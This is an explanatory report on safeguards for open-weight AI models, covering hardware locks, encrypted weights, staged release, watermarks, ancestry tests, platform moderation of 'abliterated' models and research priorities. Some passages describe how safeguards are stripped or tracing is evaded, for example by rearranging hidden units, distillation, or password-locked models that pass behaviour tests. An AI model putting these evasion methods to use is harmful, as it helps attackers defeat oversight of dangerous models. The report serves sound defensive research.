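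The check depends on a chain of trust. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, each piece of software verifies the next before running it. The chip then signs a statement of what it has loaded, and the developer checks the signature and sends the key that unlocks the weights. If the approved program includes a filter and does not permit fine-tuning, the user can run the model on their own machine but cannot switch off its external safeguards. No safeguard built into the weights has achieved this, but the protection fails if the manufacturer's key leaks or any program in the chain has a serious flaw.

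Such a lock would exclude many of the people who benefit most from open weights. Of the ten AI chips that Clifford and colleagues compared in 2024, only Nvidia's H100 and H200 had a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's older A100 lacked one, as did the chips from AMD, Google and four other companies. A university with older equipment would have to buy new chips or do without the model, and Casper and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for developers with fewer resources.

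Clifford and colleagues designed locks that use fewer resources and need no protected environment. Some rely on training a model to fail in number formats that unapproved chips use. An unapproved chip can get round this by imitating the approved format in software, but doing so roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Other locks encrypt the weights with a key derived from a chip's physical quirks. A key based on the chip's timing has at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities, and two different Nvidia graphics cards produced the same key. The initial state of a chip's memory can supply a key long enough for standard encryption. The team tested the encryption on a small image classifier, so its behaviour on a large language model has yet to be shown.

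These locks are designed to stop an attacker who has the locked file but no approved chip, but in a public release the attacker can buy one. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own. A trusted execution environment is meant to withstand even the machine's owner, but the owner has physical possession and plenty of time. Every copy also contains the same weights, so one person who extracts them can publish them for everyone.

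A developer could pay a specialist laboratory to attack a certified chip within a stated budget, and could count the prospective users who own suitable hardware, but no test could rule out that one of thousands of owners will eventually break the chip's protections.

One form of hardware binding is already on the market. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, as of 2026 the company Taalas produces chips with a single model's weights built permanently into the circuits. They generate about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a graphics chip. That speed may help adoption by attracting buyers who have no interest in safety. But a developer could not correct the weights without replacing the chip, and how hard it is to read them out of the circuits would also need testing.

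### Homomorphic encryption

Nearly all work on homomorphic encryption for AI protects the user. The user encrypts a question, and a server computes the answer without being able to read it, using weights that the server can read. A protected release needs the reverse, which *PrivDNN* (2026) calls the model encryption approach. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the user, who can run the model but can't read the weights. The owner then decrypts the output. In Casper and colleagues' version, the owner also encrypts every input.

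The range that Casper and colleagues considered practical includes models with 50 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 20,000 times as large. Research on encrypted prompts has since narrowed that gap. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports processing a prompt with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in 43 seconds on several Nvidia chips. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds for a 128-token input on a single H100. A trillion-weight model is still 125 times as large as the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and both systems leave the weights readable on the server. Fan and colleagues state that they do not try to protect the weights.

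Those times cover only reading a prompt, and writing an answer takes far longer. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran the whole process under encryption on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. They also counted the operations that larger models would need.

| Model | Time per generated token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 minutes (measured) |
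| Llama-3-8B | At least 26 minutes (projected) |
| Llama-3-70B | At least 96 minutes (projected) |

At 9 minutes a token, a 1,000-token answer would take more than six days, and a text that long would not fit in the memory of the single chip used. The projections count only bootstrapping, the slow operation that refreshes encrypted numbers so that the computation can continue. Each bootstrapping operation took 368 milliseconds, but Cerium does one in 7.5 milliseconds on several chips, so better software could cut these times considerably.

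Memory may be harder to reduce. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the 8-billion-weight Llama needs 112 terabytes once its weights are encoded for encrypted computation. They shrink this about a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in the encoding of unencrypted weights, but this would probably not work on encrypted weights, which should look random. Encryption also normally doubles the size by turning each encoded block into a pair, so an encrypted copy of that model, packed the same way, would take more than 200 terabytes. At the same ratio, the user would have to download and store about 28,000 terabytes for a trillion-weight model, compared with two for the original. A more compact encoding might improve on this rough estimate, but it would have to do so by a factor of thousands.

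Researchers could already encrypt the weights of a small model and measure its speed, memory use and accuracy. Nothing known rules out doing the same with a trillion weights, but it would take far more computation than is now practical. Even if it became practical, the developer would still have to handle every input and output, and hosting the model already gives the developer that control at ordinary speed.

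### Whether partial release is open release

Advocates of open weights can fairly object that none of these arrangements is an open release. The user cannot run the whole model independently, and the developer can still cut off access or, with a locked chip, decide which programs run. Casper and colleagues accept this, and discuss the three techniques only as possible steps in which a developer can monitor use and assess risks before a full release.

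That reply works only if the developer learns something from the intermediate step that could change its decision. Split inference might make this possible, because users can modify the layers they hold while the developer watches the traffic. The developer learns almost nothing from a locked chip running offline unless the approved program sends data back, and homomorphic encryption is too slow to attract realistic use. An ordinary hosted preview and a fine-tuning service would provide most of the same information without exposing any weights, so they seem better to start with.

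The reply also assumes that the developer has not already decided whether to release the weights. A preview before a fixed release date can delay the risk but not prevent it, and without a date the developer may never release the weights it promised. A developer could address both problems by announcing in advance which findings would stop the release and publishing the weights if none of them appears. Some models might never qualify, as Özcan and colleagues expect that growing capabilities could eventually make certain models unsafe at any level of openness.

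### Withdrawing and replacing a released model

After release, a developer can still make a model less convenient to get. If it removes the files from the main download site, programs that automatically fetch them stop working, companies that offer the model as a service may drop it, and new users have to search for a copy. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of 3 million downloads a month, a model withdrawn after even one week would already have been downloaded about 700,000 times, though many of those would be repeat downloads by the same organisations.

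Withdrawing a released model mainly protects honest users, because anyone who wants to misuse it can still get it from a single public copy. Withdrawal may be more effective for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, for example, would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Most users of such a model probably depend on a hosting company, which a developer or a government can ask to stop offering it.

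A replacement gives people a reason to switch only if it does their work at least as well as the old version. The developer also has to explain what was wrong with the old version, or people with a working copy will see no need to replace it. Attackers can use the same explanation to learn which version to keep.

A hosting site could measure how well a withdrawal worked by counting how often people still downloaded copies of the model from other accounts. Many of those copies would have new names and slightly different weights, so the site would first need a way to recognise them.

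## Identifying and tracing released models

A hosting site looking for copies of a withdrawn model would have to pick them out from a very large number of modified models. Several groups have tried to count the ones altered to stop refusing requests, which people who share them usually call "uncensored" or "abliterated".

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July with any of three tags for removed safeguards. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, a figure that appears to come from the British non-profit Tech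 Against Terrorism and to date from late September. An older study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), relied less on labels. It mapped relationships between models and datasets, such as fine-tuning and merging, and found over 11,000 uncensored models using a program trained on a small set of known examples.

The number of altered models probably did not quadruple between July and September, because one altered model can appear in many repositories (folders of files) as people compress it to different sizes or upload it again. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced 73 redistributions on Hugging Face to a single commissioned model. Only the two figures from WXXI News seem comparable, and they suggest roughly tenfold growth in about two years. Any count based on labels also misses altered models whose uploaders don't mention the change.

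10a Labs also identified 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used uncensored models. It classed 25 per cent of the applications as explicitly malicious.

To measure the effect of the alteration, Tech Against Terrorism gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. It scored each model out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on the more serious subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before alteration and about 3 afterwards. Every abliterated model failed the test, while open-weight models in general scored about as well as closed ones. This agrees with the tampering evaluations, in which refusal training never survived deliberate modification.

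The group's main result, that three in five models failed, needs careful interpretation because a model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The benchmark also measures whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

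The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B behave very differently, but their weights are probably almost the same, so a test that shows where a model came from can't show whether it still refuses. Anyone screening a platform needs to know both, and the three tools below mostly show where a model came from.

### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark is a hidden signal that its owner can detect. Text watermarks for closed models work while the model is writing. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the program slightly raises the chance of choosing a green token. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, the detector calculates

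$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which is how far the count lies above the expected number, in standard deviations. With $\gamma=0.25$, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A developer willing to accept false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary texts would flag any text with 61 or more.

Anyone running an open-weight model can skip this step, like any external safeguard, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights. One way is distillation, which trains a copy of the model to reproduce the watermarked version's probabilities, so that it favours green tokens without any extra program. Another method, GaussMark, adds small, secret random numbers to some of the weights. To check a text, the developer calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely, and tests whether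 the direction of that change lines up with the secret numbers.

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) put both watermarks into Llama 2 7B and then modified the model in ways ordinary users do. They generated 100 texts of 200 tokens from each version and measured how many the detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled mark | GaussMark |
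|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Merging, half marked and half original | 50% | 68% |
| Merging, 90 per cent original | 4% | 10% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |

Both marks survived quantization, probably because it is designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible. They also largely survived pruning, which deletes the less important weights. When the detector was tested on news articles, fine-tuning on mathematics did less damage than fine-tuning on web text, but the mark had faded further on mathematical text.

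Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that the merging test was harsher than normal practice, because it mixed the marked model with its unmarked original. People usually merge models descended from the same release, which would all carry the mark, and a developer could keep the unmarked original private. The fine-tuning results are more worrying because 500 steps were enough to hide the mark in most texts, even though nobody was trying to remove it.

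Merging matters because people have shared over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) used an approach similar to TAR's simulated attacks. At each step of the distillation, they temporarily merged the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and trained it so that the mixture still carried the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51, at a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on text about the fine-tuning subject, and to 28–40 per cent on other text.

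A mark survives fine-tuning somewhat better if the model is trained on it for longer. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a mark into a GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was 91 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the usual amount of training. After the same number of steps on web text, it was 84 per cent, compared with 73 per cent. They note that this extra training would be expensive for larger models, and that the mark would still fade under longer fine-tuning.

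A watermark too weak to identify a single text may still identify a model. Suppose investigators can run a suspect model and generate 100 unrelated texts. An unmarked model would trigger the detector about 5 times, with a standard deviation of about 2. If the suspect model triggers it 22 times, as the distilled watermark did after the longest fine-tuning on web text, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Published detection rates for single texts therefore understate how useful weight watermarks could be for tracing models, though not for tracing a document found online.

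### Testing whether one model descends from another

A watermark works only if the developer added one before release. Heritage inference instead compares models' weights for signs of a shared origin. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started training from separately randomized weights. If they didn't, one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a common ancestor.

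The test uses the fact that the order of the hidden units inside a network's layers is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, along with their connections, gives a model with exactly the same output. If two models are unrelated, a shuffled copy of the first is just as likely to resemble the second as the first model itself. But if the second is a fine-tuned version of the first, unit 17 in one should still look like unit 17 in the other, and shuffling destroys the match. With $m$ shuffled copies, the test gives

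$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original}}{m+1}$$

A small $p$ means that unrelated models would rarely match this closely. With 99 shuffled copies, $p$ cannot fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version that pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs keep their original order. This version needs no shuffling and can produce far smaller values of $p$.

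They tried it on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B and publicly documented histories, which make 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with $p$ below $10^{-300}$. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than the *Deep Ignorance* models were pretrained on in total. Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable, since a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 differed more from its parent than some unrelated models did. The test also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral came from Llama 2 70B.

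Similar training doesn't lead to a false finding of shared ancestry either. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, the test found no relationship between them.

That strength is also why the test fails on distilled models. A distilled model starts from fresh random weights instead of copying those of the model it imitates, so Zhu and colleagues define it as independent. It may still inherit a dangerous ability from that model. Casper and colleagues mention a more recent method that compares models without access to their weights and might help.

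Merged models cause a different problem because they have two or more parents, while existing methods for drawing family trees assume one. An investigator might show that a merged model is related to each of its parents, but Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can yet accurately measure how much each parent contributed. If one parent was trained for hacking and the other for translation, the size of each contribution may be what the investigator most needs to know.

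### Searching a whole platform

Checking one pair of models takes little computing. The difficulty is the number of pairs, which for $n$ models is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Hugging Face hosted 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, which make about 20 billion pairs. Comparing them all on a single machine would take more than 600 years at one second per pair, which is optimistic for files of many gigabytes.

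A platform could instead compare each model only with a list of known originals. A list of 500 would require 100 million comparisons, and 2,000 new uploads a day would add a million more each day. Casper and colleagues say that charting Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, which presumably assumes a shortcut like this. But the platform would learn only that a model descends from, say, Llama 3.1, not which of thousands of intermediate versions it came through.

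Comparing 20 billion pairs of unrelated models at a threshold of $p<0.01$ would produce about 200 million false matches. The p-values in the Llama tests are small enough to allow a much stricter threshold. At $p<10^{-12}$, the expected number of false matches is 0.02.

Tests for what a model is meant to do have no comparable guarantee. Let $r$ be the share of models on a platform that someone has built for crime, $s$ the share of those that a screening program catches, and $f$ the share of other models that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged models that are false alarms is

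$$\frac{f(1-r)}{f(1-r)+sr}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 200,000 models are criminal tools, and that the program catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 190 criminal tools and 3,996 other models, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be false. Checking every flagged model by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 700 hours. If the program wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other models, there would be about 20 false alarms and the list would be manageable. When targets are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate matters much more than catching the last few per cent of them.

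### Proof of training

Heritage inference works backwards from a finished model, while proof of training has the developer create evidence of the model's origin during training. Before training, the developer publishes a short code computed from the training data, which commits it to that data without revealing it. After training, it produces a mathematical proof that running the stated procedure on that data gives the model's weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone can check it without seeing the data.

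Such a proof could show that a developer excluded particular documents from the training data or applied a particular kind of safety training. This would be valuable for data filtering because outsiders could check the developer's claim without seeing the excluded documents.

The obstacle is the computation a proof requires, which grows with the length of the training run because the proof has to account for the calculations that produced the weights. Casper and colleagues call this computation prohibitive for models with billions of weights trained on trillions of pieces of data. As a hypothetical example, if proving a calculation took a thousand times as much computing as doing it, a proof for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4 billion, compared with about $4 million for its training. Developers might be able to prove fine-tuning runs sooner because they are much shorter.

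Even a proof that was easy to produce would show only that a procedure was followed. It could confirm that a filter ran on every document, but not that the filter recognised every dangerous one. Casper and colleagues also note that many safety techniques are hard to state precisely enough to prove. A proof stops applying once someone modifies the model. Companies along a supply chain could each add a proof for their own changes, but a person who had stripped out the safeguards would not supply one.

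### Ordinary use and deliberate concealment

Researchers can validate a tracing method for ordinary use by running it on models with known histories and counting its mistakes. The results apply reasonably well to other models whose uploaders have no reason to hide anything, since they will keep fine-tuning, compressing and merging models in the usual ways. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin will look for a change the tests didn't cover.

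The exact version of the heritage test is easy to evade. Rearranging a model's hidden units after fine-tuning makes it look unrelated to its parent without changing its output. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to withstand this. In the networks they studied, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming connections, which must be rearranged together for the model to keep working. The second test matches the hidden units of two models twice, using a different set of connections each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

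This test was reliable on all the pairs Zhu and colleagues tried, even when they had replaced one of the model's layers with one trained from scratch. It also works between models of different sizes, and they used it to identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B to make a model with 3 billion weights. But its values of $p$ no longer come with a mathematical guarantee, and Zhu and colleagues say they cannot list every way of disguising a model. They describe the adversary they simulated as only "somewhat strong". Distillation would still defeat the test, though it is much more expensive than rearranging units.

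People find altered models by searching for the name of the original and a word such as "uncensored", so an uploader who hides both will get fewer downloads. The copies that spread most widely should therefore be among the easiest to trace. Tracing is weakest when someone downloads a model, alters it privately and never shares it, because the altered copy never appears on any platform.

After an incident, investigators face a much easier task than a platform does. They have one suspect model or a set of texts and perhaps a dozen likely sources, so they need a dozen comparisons instead of billions. They also already have some reason for suspicion, so false alarms are less of a problem. Tracing could help them identify which release a criminal tool was built on, enforce a licence, or warn companies whose products descend from a model with a newly discovered backdoor. Over time, records of which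 releases turn up in harmful tools would give developers better evidence for future release decisions. But a match doesn't identify the person who altered the model, and it comes too late to prevent the harm.

Developers have shown little public interest in identifying or tracing their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of tracing tools.

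### What hosting platforms do

Moderation by hosting sites is currently the main check on altered models. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An abliterated model isn't necessarily designed to do any of these. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, as did several by other people that were also marketed for attacks, and the company didn't answer questions about the difference. Users must accept conditions before downloading some altered models, but this is unlikely to stop anyone with bad intentions.

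Enforcement also looks weak for sexual images. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images made without the subject's consent, but the European non-profit AI Forensics found almost nothing to stop people from uploading tools that make them, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. In June 2026, seven of the nine most popular image-editing applications hosted there removed the clothes from a computer-generated picture of a woman when asked. Only 3 per cent of the applications AI Forensics audited checked their output. These applications run on Hugging Face's own service, so the company could monitor them.

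Platforms and campaigners disagree about how far moderation should go. In July, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) said it wanted action on how open models are distributed and evaluated, not a ban. Its later proposals include barring models stripped of their safeguards from public repositories. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that the company moderates continually, that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", and that some of the group's recommendations are incompatible with open research. Refusals can block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July attack. WXXI News reports that police may use a model without safeguards to simulate a possible attack.

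A ban would probably still reduce casual use, since many people take whatever the largest site offers. But the developer of one popular program for removing safeguards told WXXI News that he is making sure the program will stay available if platforms take abliterated models down. A platform could easily enforce a ban against uploaders who label their models, but if they stopped labelling them, it would have to test each model's behaviour. An uploader could evade such tests by training a model to refuse harmful requests unless the user supplied a password.

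Tracing would be more useful to platforms for blocking re-uploads of models that reviewers have already removed. The platform would compare each new upload with a short list of removed models instead of with everything it hosts. A test for shared ancestry would flag every descendant of GLM-5.3, including harmless ones, so the platform would also need to measure how closely two related models match and check its threshold on ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same original.

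## How researchers rank the work

Research on safeguards for open-weight models is still limited, and many measures, including blocking re-uploads, could use more work. Five groups have published lists of measures or research problems. Their priorities differ partly because some had a determined attacker in mind, while others were considering companies building products or the general public.

### AISI's ratings

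AISI's 2025 overview covers eleven techniques. Technical researchers on AISI's safeguards team rated techniques by how effective and robust they are and how much more research they need. The team described the ratings as best guesses and said future research could change its overall judgement.

It named data filtering and full-access audits as two of the most important techniques. Filtering reduces what a released model can do for an attacker. An audit measures what the model can still do, which the developer needs to know to judge how well the filter worked and decide whether to release the model.

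Some important techniques need less research than others. AISI regards tamper-resistant fine-tuning as a major area for future progress because people can undo current methods within minutes. For tracing models, it expects the main obstacle to be getting hosting platforms to adopt the tools. Withholding a dangerous model, which AISI calls a potentially strong defence, requires no new technique.

AISI had a stake in one of its two choices, data filtering, because it helped produce *Deep Ignorance*. The overview relies heavily on that study's finding that filtering had a tenfold advantage over defences added after training. The advantage was smaller in other comparisons, but filtering generally still did better, so AISI's preference for it over those defences looks reasonable.

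### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 problems without ranking them. They included only machine-learning techniques that matter specifically for open weights and that users cannot simply switch off. This excludes content filters, licences and incident reporting, and they say that the choice does not imply that the remaining techniques are the most important. The problems fall into five groups:

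- **Data curation (three problems):** which kinds of harm filtering can prevent, how to filter many languages and very large datasets accurately, and when a model can work out what the filter removed.
- **Tamper-resistant training (three):** how to make unlearning last, how to change a model's beliefs without side effects, and how to stop a model from using harmful documents that a user supplies.
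- **Tampering evaluations (four):** how to build common benchmarks, which modifications to test, which attacks are redundant, and how to test thousands of models.
- **Staged deployment (three):** how to keep hidden layers secure, how to make split inference fast enough, and whether hardware locks or homomorphic encryption are practical.
- **Tracing (three):** how to make watermarks durable, how to infer models' ancestry across a whole platform, and whether proof of training can work for large models.

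Casper and colleagues come closest to ranking the work when they discuss hardware locking, homomorphic encryption and proof of training. They expect these three methods to improve safety only in niche applications, even if researchers overcome the technical obstacles.

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that filtering had worked very well as a proof of concept, but that research on tamper-resistant training had made so little progress that it needed reviving. He said a large part of the trouble with tampering evaluations was that few developers had adopted them. He was still excited about the prospects for better training methods, and he saw the poor results as a reason to do more work on those methods.

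Casper's agreement with AISI about filtering is weaker evidence than it looks, because he worked on *Deep Ignorance* and four of the 22 researchers who wrote the list of problems had AISI affiliations. The opinions are informed, but they come from overlapping groups that rely on much of the same evidence.

### Lists that start from products and the public

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) sorts 15 strategies by when they take effect and who can carry them out. The list came from a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub. Ten strategies aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Srikumar and colleagues assign them to model developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application developers.

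Sexual images made without the subject's consent show why researchers divide the work this way. A developer can screen its training data for harmful images, a hosting service can remove models tailored to produce them, and an application can detect them and let users report them. Social media companies can limit the spread of any that get through. None of these companies controls the whole chain, whereas the provider of a closed model might.

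Srikumar and colleagues do not rate the strategies, but they warn that licences may have little effect because they are hard to enforce, and that outside evaluations need a supply of skilled evaluators. They also want product-safety rules to cover reckless use as well as deliberate misuse, which they say may call for public-safety measures. This fits the evidence that tamper resistance is more promising against accidents than against attackers.

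*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the priorities of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who met in San Francisco in November 2024. They recommend giving affected communities more say, building content filters that keep up with new uses, and sharing safety tools. They also want stronger safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools, and a fuller catalogue of harms.

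François and colleagues start from the view that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model. One of their examples is speech-to-text software that added racial commentary and imaginary treatments to patients' medical records. This happened without anyone tampering with a model, so tamper resistance would not have helped. But according to Casper and colleagues, their paper does not cover tampering evaluations, staged deployment or tracing.

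Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model only as openly as its demonstrated safety justifies. They say the most immediate priority is to find out what open-weight models can do in specific threat scenarios, because nobody can set a sensible release threshold without knowing this. They also call for investment in safeguards and in society's ability to withstand misuse.

| Source | How the list was chosen or sorted | Main priorities | Main concern |
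|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Effectiveness, robustness and need for research | Data filtering and full-access audits | Misuse of modified models |
| Casper and colleagues | Technical methods specific to open weights | 16 unranked problems; three methods expected to be niche | Tampering and untracked spread |
| Srikumar and colleagues | When a measure takes effect and who can act | 15 unranked strategies | Gaps in responsibility between companies |
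| François and colleagues | Needs of people who build and use open systems | Participation, filters, shared tools, agents and a catalogue of harms | Harm from everyday products |
| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety | Threat testing, release standards, safeguards and preparedness | Severe misuse of advanced models |

The lists differ most over content filters. François and colleagues make them a priority, while Casper and colleagues leave them out because anyone running the model can disable them. Each position makes sense for the harms that group has in mind. A funder has to decide which harms it most wants to reduce before using the lists to choose projects.

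### What developers report

Casper and colleagues also checked which safeguards developers had written about. They chose the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released foundation models in 2025, using download figures from 15 October that year. They then read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model or model family.

The documents for six of the ten models mentioned curating data for safety. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 reports covered it in one to three sentences, the documents for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 in about a paragraph, and IBM's Granite-3.3 report in a whole section. Some of these passages described training after pretraining, which gives no reason to expect the resistance to tampering that *Deep Ignorance* found. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, and no developer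 mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or tracing. The documents for the other four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, mentioned none of the five groups.

Image and video generators did no better. Of those that earlier research had linked to deepfakes, only the reports for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned safety-focused data curation, in one to three sentences each.

A developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it, and the length of a description is a poor guide to its quality. The survey also left out separate filter models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all released. It describes practices in 2025, and Moonshot and Tencent have since sold access to models before publishing the weights.

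Even so, developers had published very little that would help anyone judge their safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using these techniques, may be using them without saying so, or may not yet have methods that work. The last possibility cannot explain the lack of tampering tests, because OpenAI had already shown that a developer could run them.

### Why developers have little reason to do more

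Casper and colleagues say that private developers currently have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open-weight models. Suppose a safeguard costs its developer $c$ in work and lost usefulness, and reduces the expected harm to everyone by $h$. It is worth having if $h>c$. But a developer that considers only its own interests will use it only if

$$s\,h>c$$

where $s$ is the share of the harm that comes back to the developer through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. With invented figures, a safeguard that prevents 100 million dollars of harm and costs 5 million is an excellent bargain for society. If $s$ is 2 per cent, it saves the developer only 2 million, so the developer does without it.

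For open weights, $s$ is probably small, because investigators may not know which release a harmful model came from, and the developer can fairly say that somebody else removed the safeguards. François and colleagues note that where regulation is missing or unsettled, the risk to a developer's reputation is often the main reason to add safety measures. They also report that the available tools often duplicate each other or don't work together, which raises $c$ for companies that build on open models.

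Competition makes the problem worse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for additional safety testing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. These rivals lost nothing by publishing less. Özcan and colleagues also warn that one serious misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. All open-weight developers therefore share an interest in safety, but each would benefit from leaving the work and expense to the others.

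Researchers have weak incentives too. Enough tampering can defeat any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues describe the work as a risky investment with limited reward. Some major developers do not consistently promise legal protection to outsiders who test their safeguards in good faith, and some create legal or technical obstacles to that testing. Casper and colleagues also worry that, without common tests, developers might add superficial safeguards to get good results. A release standard would therefore need independent tests, because developers could otherwise meet it with safeguards that only appear to work.

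### Whether AI agents will supply the missing skill

Because computing costs so little, tamper resistance mainly deters people who lack the skill to get around it. AI agents could do the technical work for them.

One good reason to expect this is that fine-tuning is ordinary machine-learning engineering, which AI companies are trying hard to automate. It also suits an agent because each attempt takes little compute and a program can score the result. TamperBench's search program already chose attack settings automatically. An agent would also have to prepare the data, diagnose failures and change its approach when a defence blocked the first one, but these are common tasks in software work.

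A closed agent can refuse an attacker's request, and its provider can notice the request and close the account. These protections help only while open-weight agents are too weak to do the same job, because the attacker can otherwise use one whose refusals somebody has already removed. Open models trail closed ones by months, so the protections are unlikely to last long.

A better reply is that engineering is only part of the skill. Someone restoring dangerous knowledge to a filtered model also has to choose sound material and recognise wrong answers. An agent may be bad at both if the model behind it never learned the subject, but the attacker could use a different model that did. How much expertise the attacker needs may therefore depend on the most knowledgeable model available to them, which the filtered model's developer does not control.

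With agents, people seem likely to need little skill to undo refusal training and methods like TAR, but restoring filtered knowledge may require skill for somewhat longer. Researchers could measure the difference by asking novices with an agent, novices without one, and experts to restore a harmless subject that a developer had filtered out, then comparing the results.

If skill stops being an obstacle, defenders are left with the cost of data and computing, which is likely to fall. Suppose it falls by a factor of $g$ each year. To keep an attack above a budget $B$ for $t$ years, a safeguard must make it cost at least

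$$C_0=B\,g^{t}$$

today. If costs halve every year, keeping an attack above 10,000 dollars for three years requires a starting cost of 80,000 dollars. The computing for one attack on *Deep Ignorance* cost about 68. There is also a ceiling, because an attacker will not pay more to modify a model than it would cost to train an equally dangerous one from scratch, and that cost is falling too.

### Safeguards, society's defences or withholding

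If safeguards only delay attackers, the effort might do more good elsewhere, such as in making society harder to attack. Özcan and colleagues call for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity for power grids and nuclear facilities. In *Beyond the Binary*, they also call for tighter controls on laboratory equipment and chemical ingredients, and for national teams that watch for AI-enabled attacks.

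The best argument for these measures is that they work whichever model an attacker uses, including a stolen one or one trained in secret, and don't require every AI developer to cooperate. Someone who gets accurate instructions from a modified model still needs materials, and a DNA supplier can refuse to provide them without knowing that AI was involved.

The main objection is that society's defences take time to build. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but that defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. If open models reach a dangerous ability within months of closed ones, most defences may not be ready.

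Supporters of safeguards can reply that even an imperfect one is useful because it gives society more time to prepare. This argument holds if the delay is long enough, but so far the evidence for that is poor, because the attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models took only about 17 hours of training once the data was ready. Casper and colleagues argue more modestly that each method is imperfect but several together can substantially improve risk management. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper resistance and unlearning, despite their poor results.

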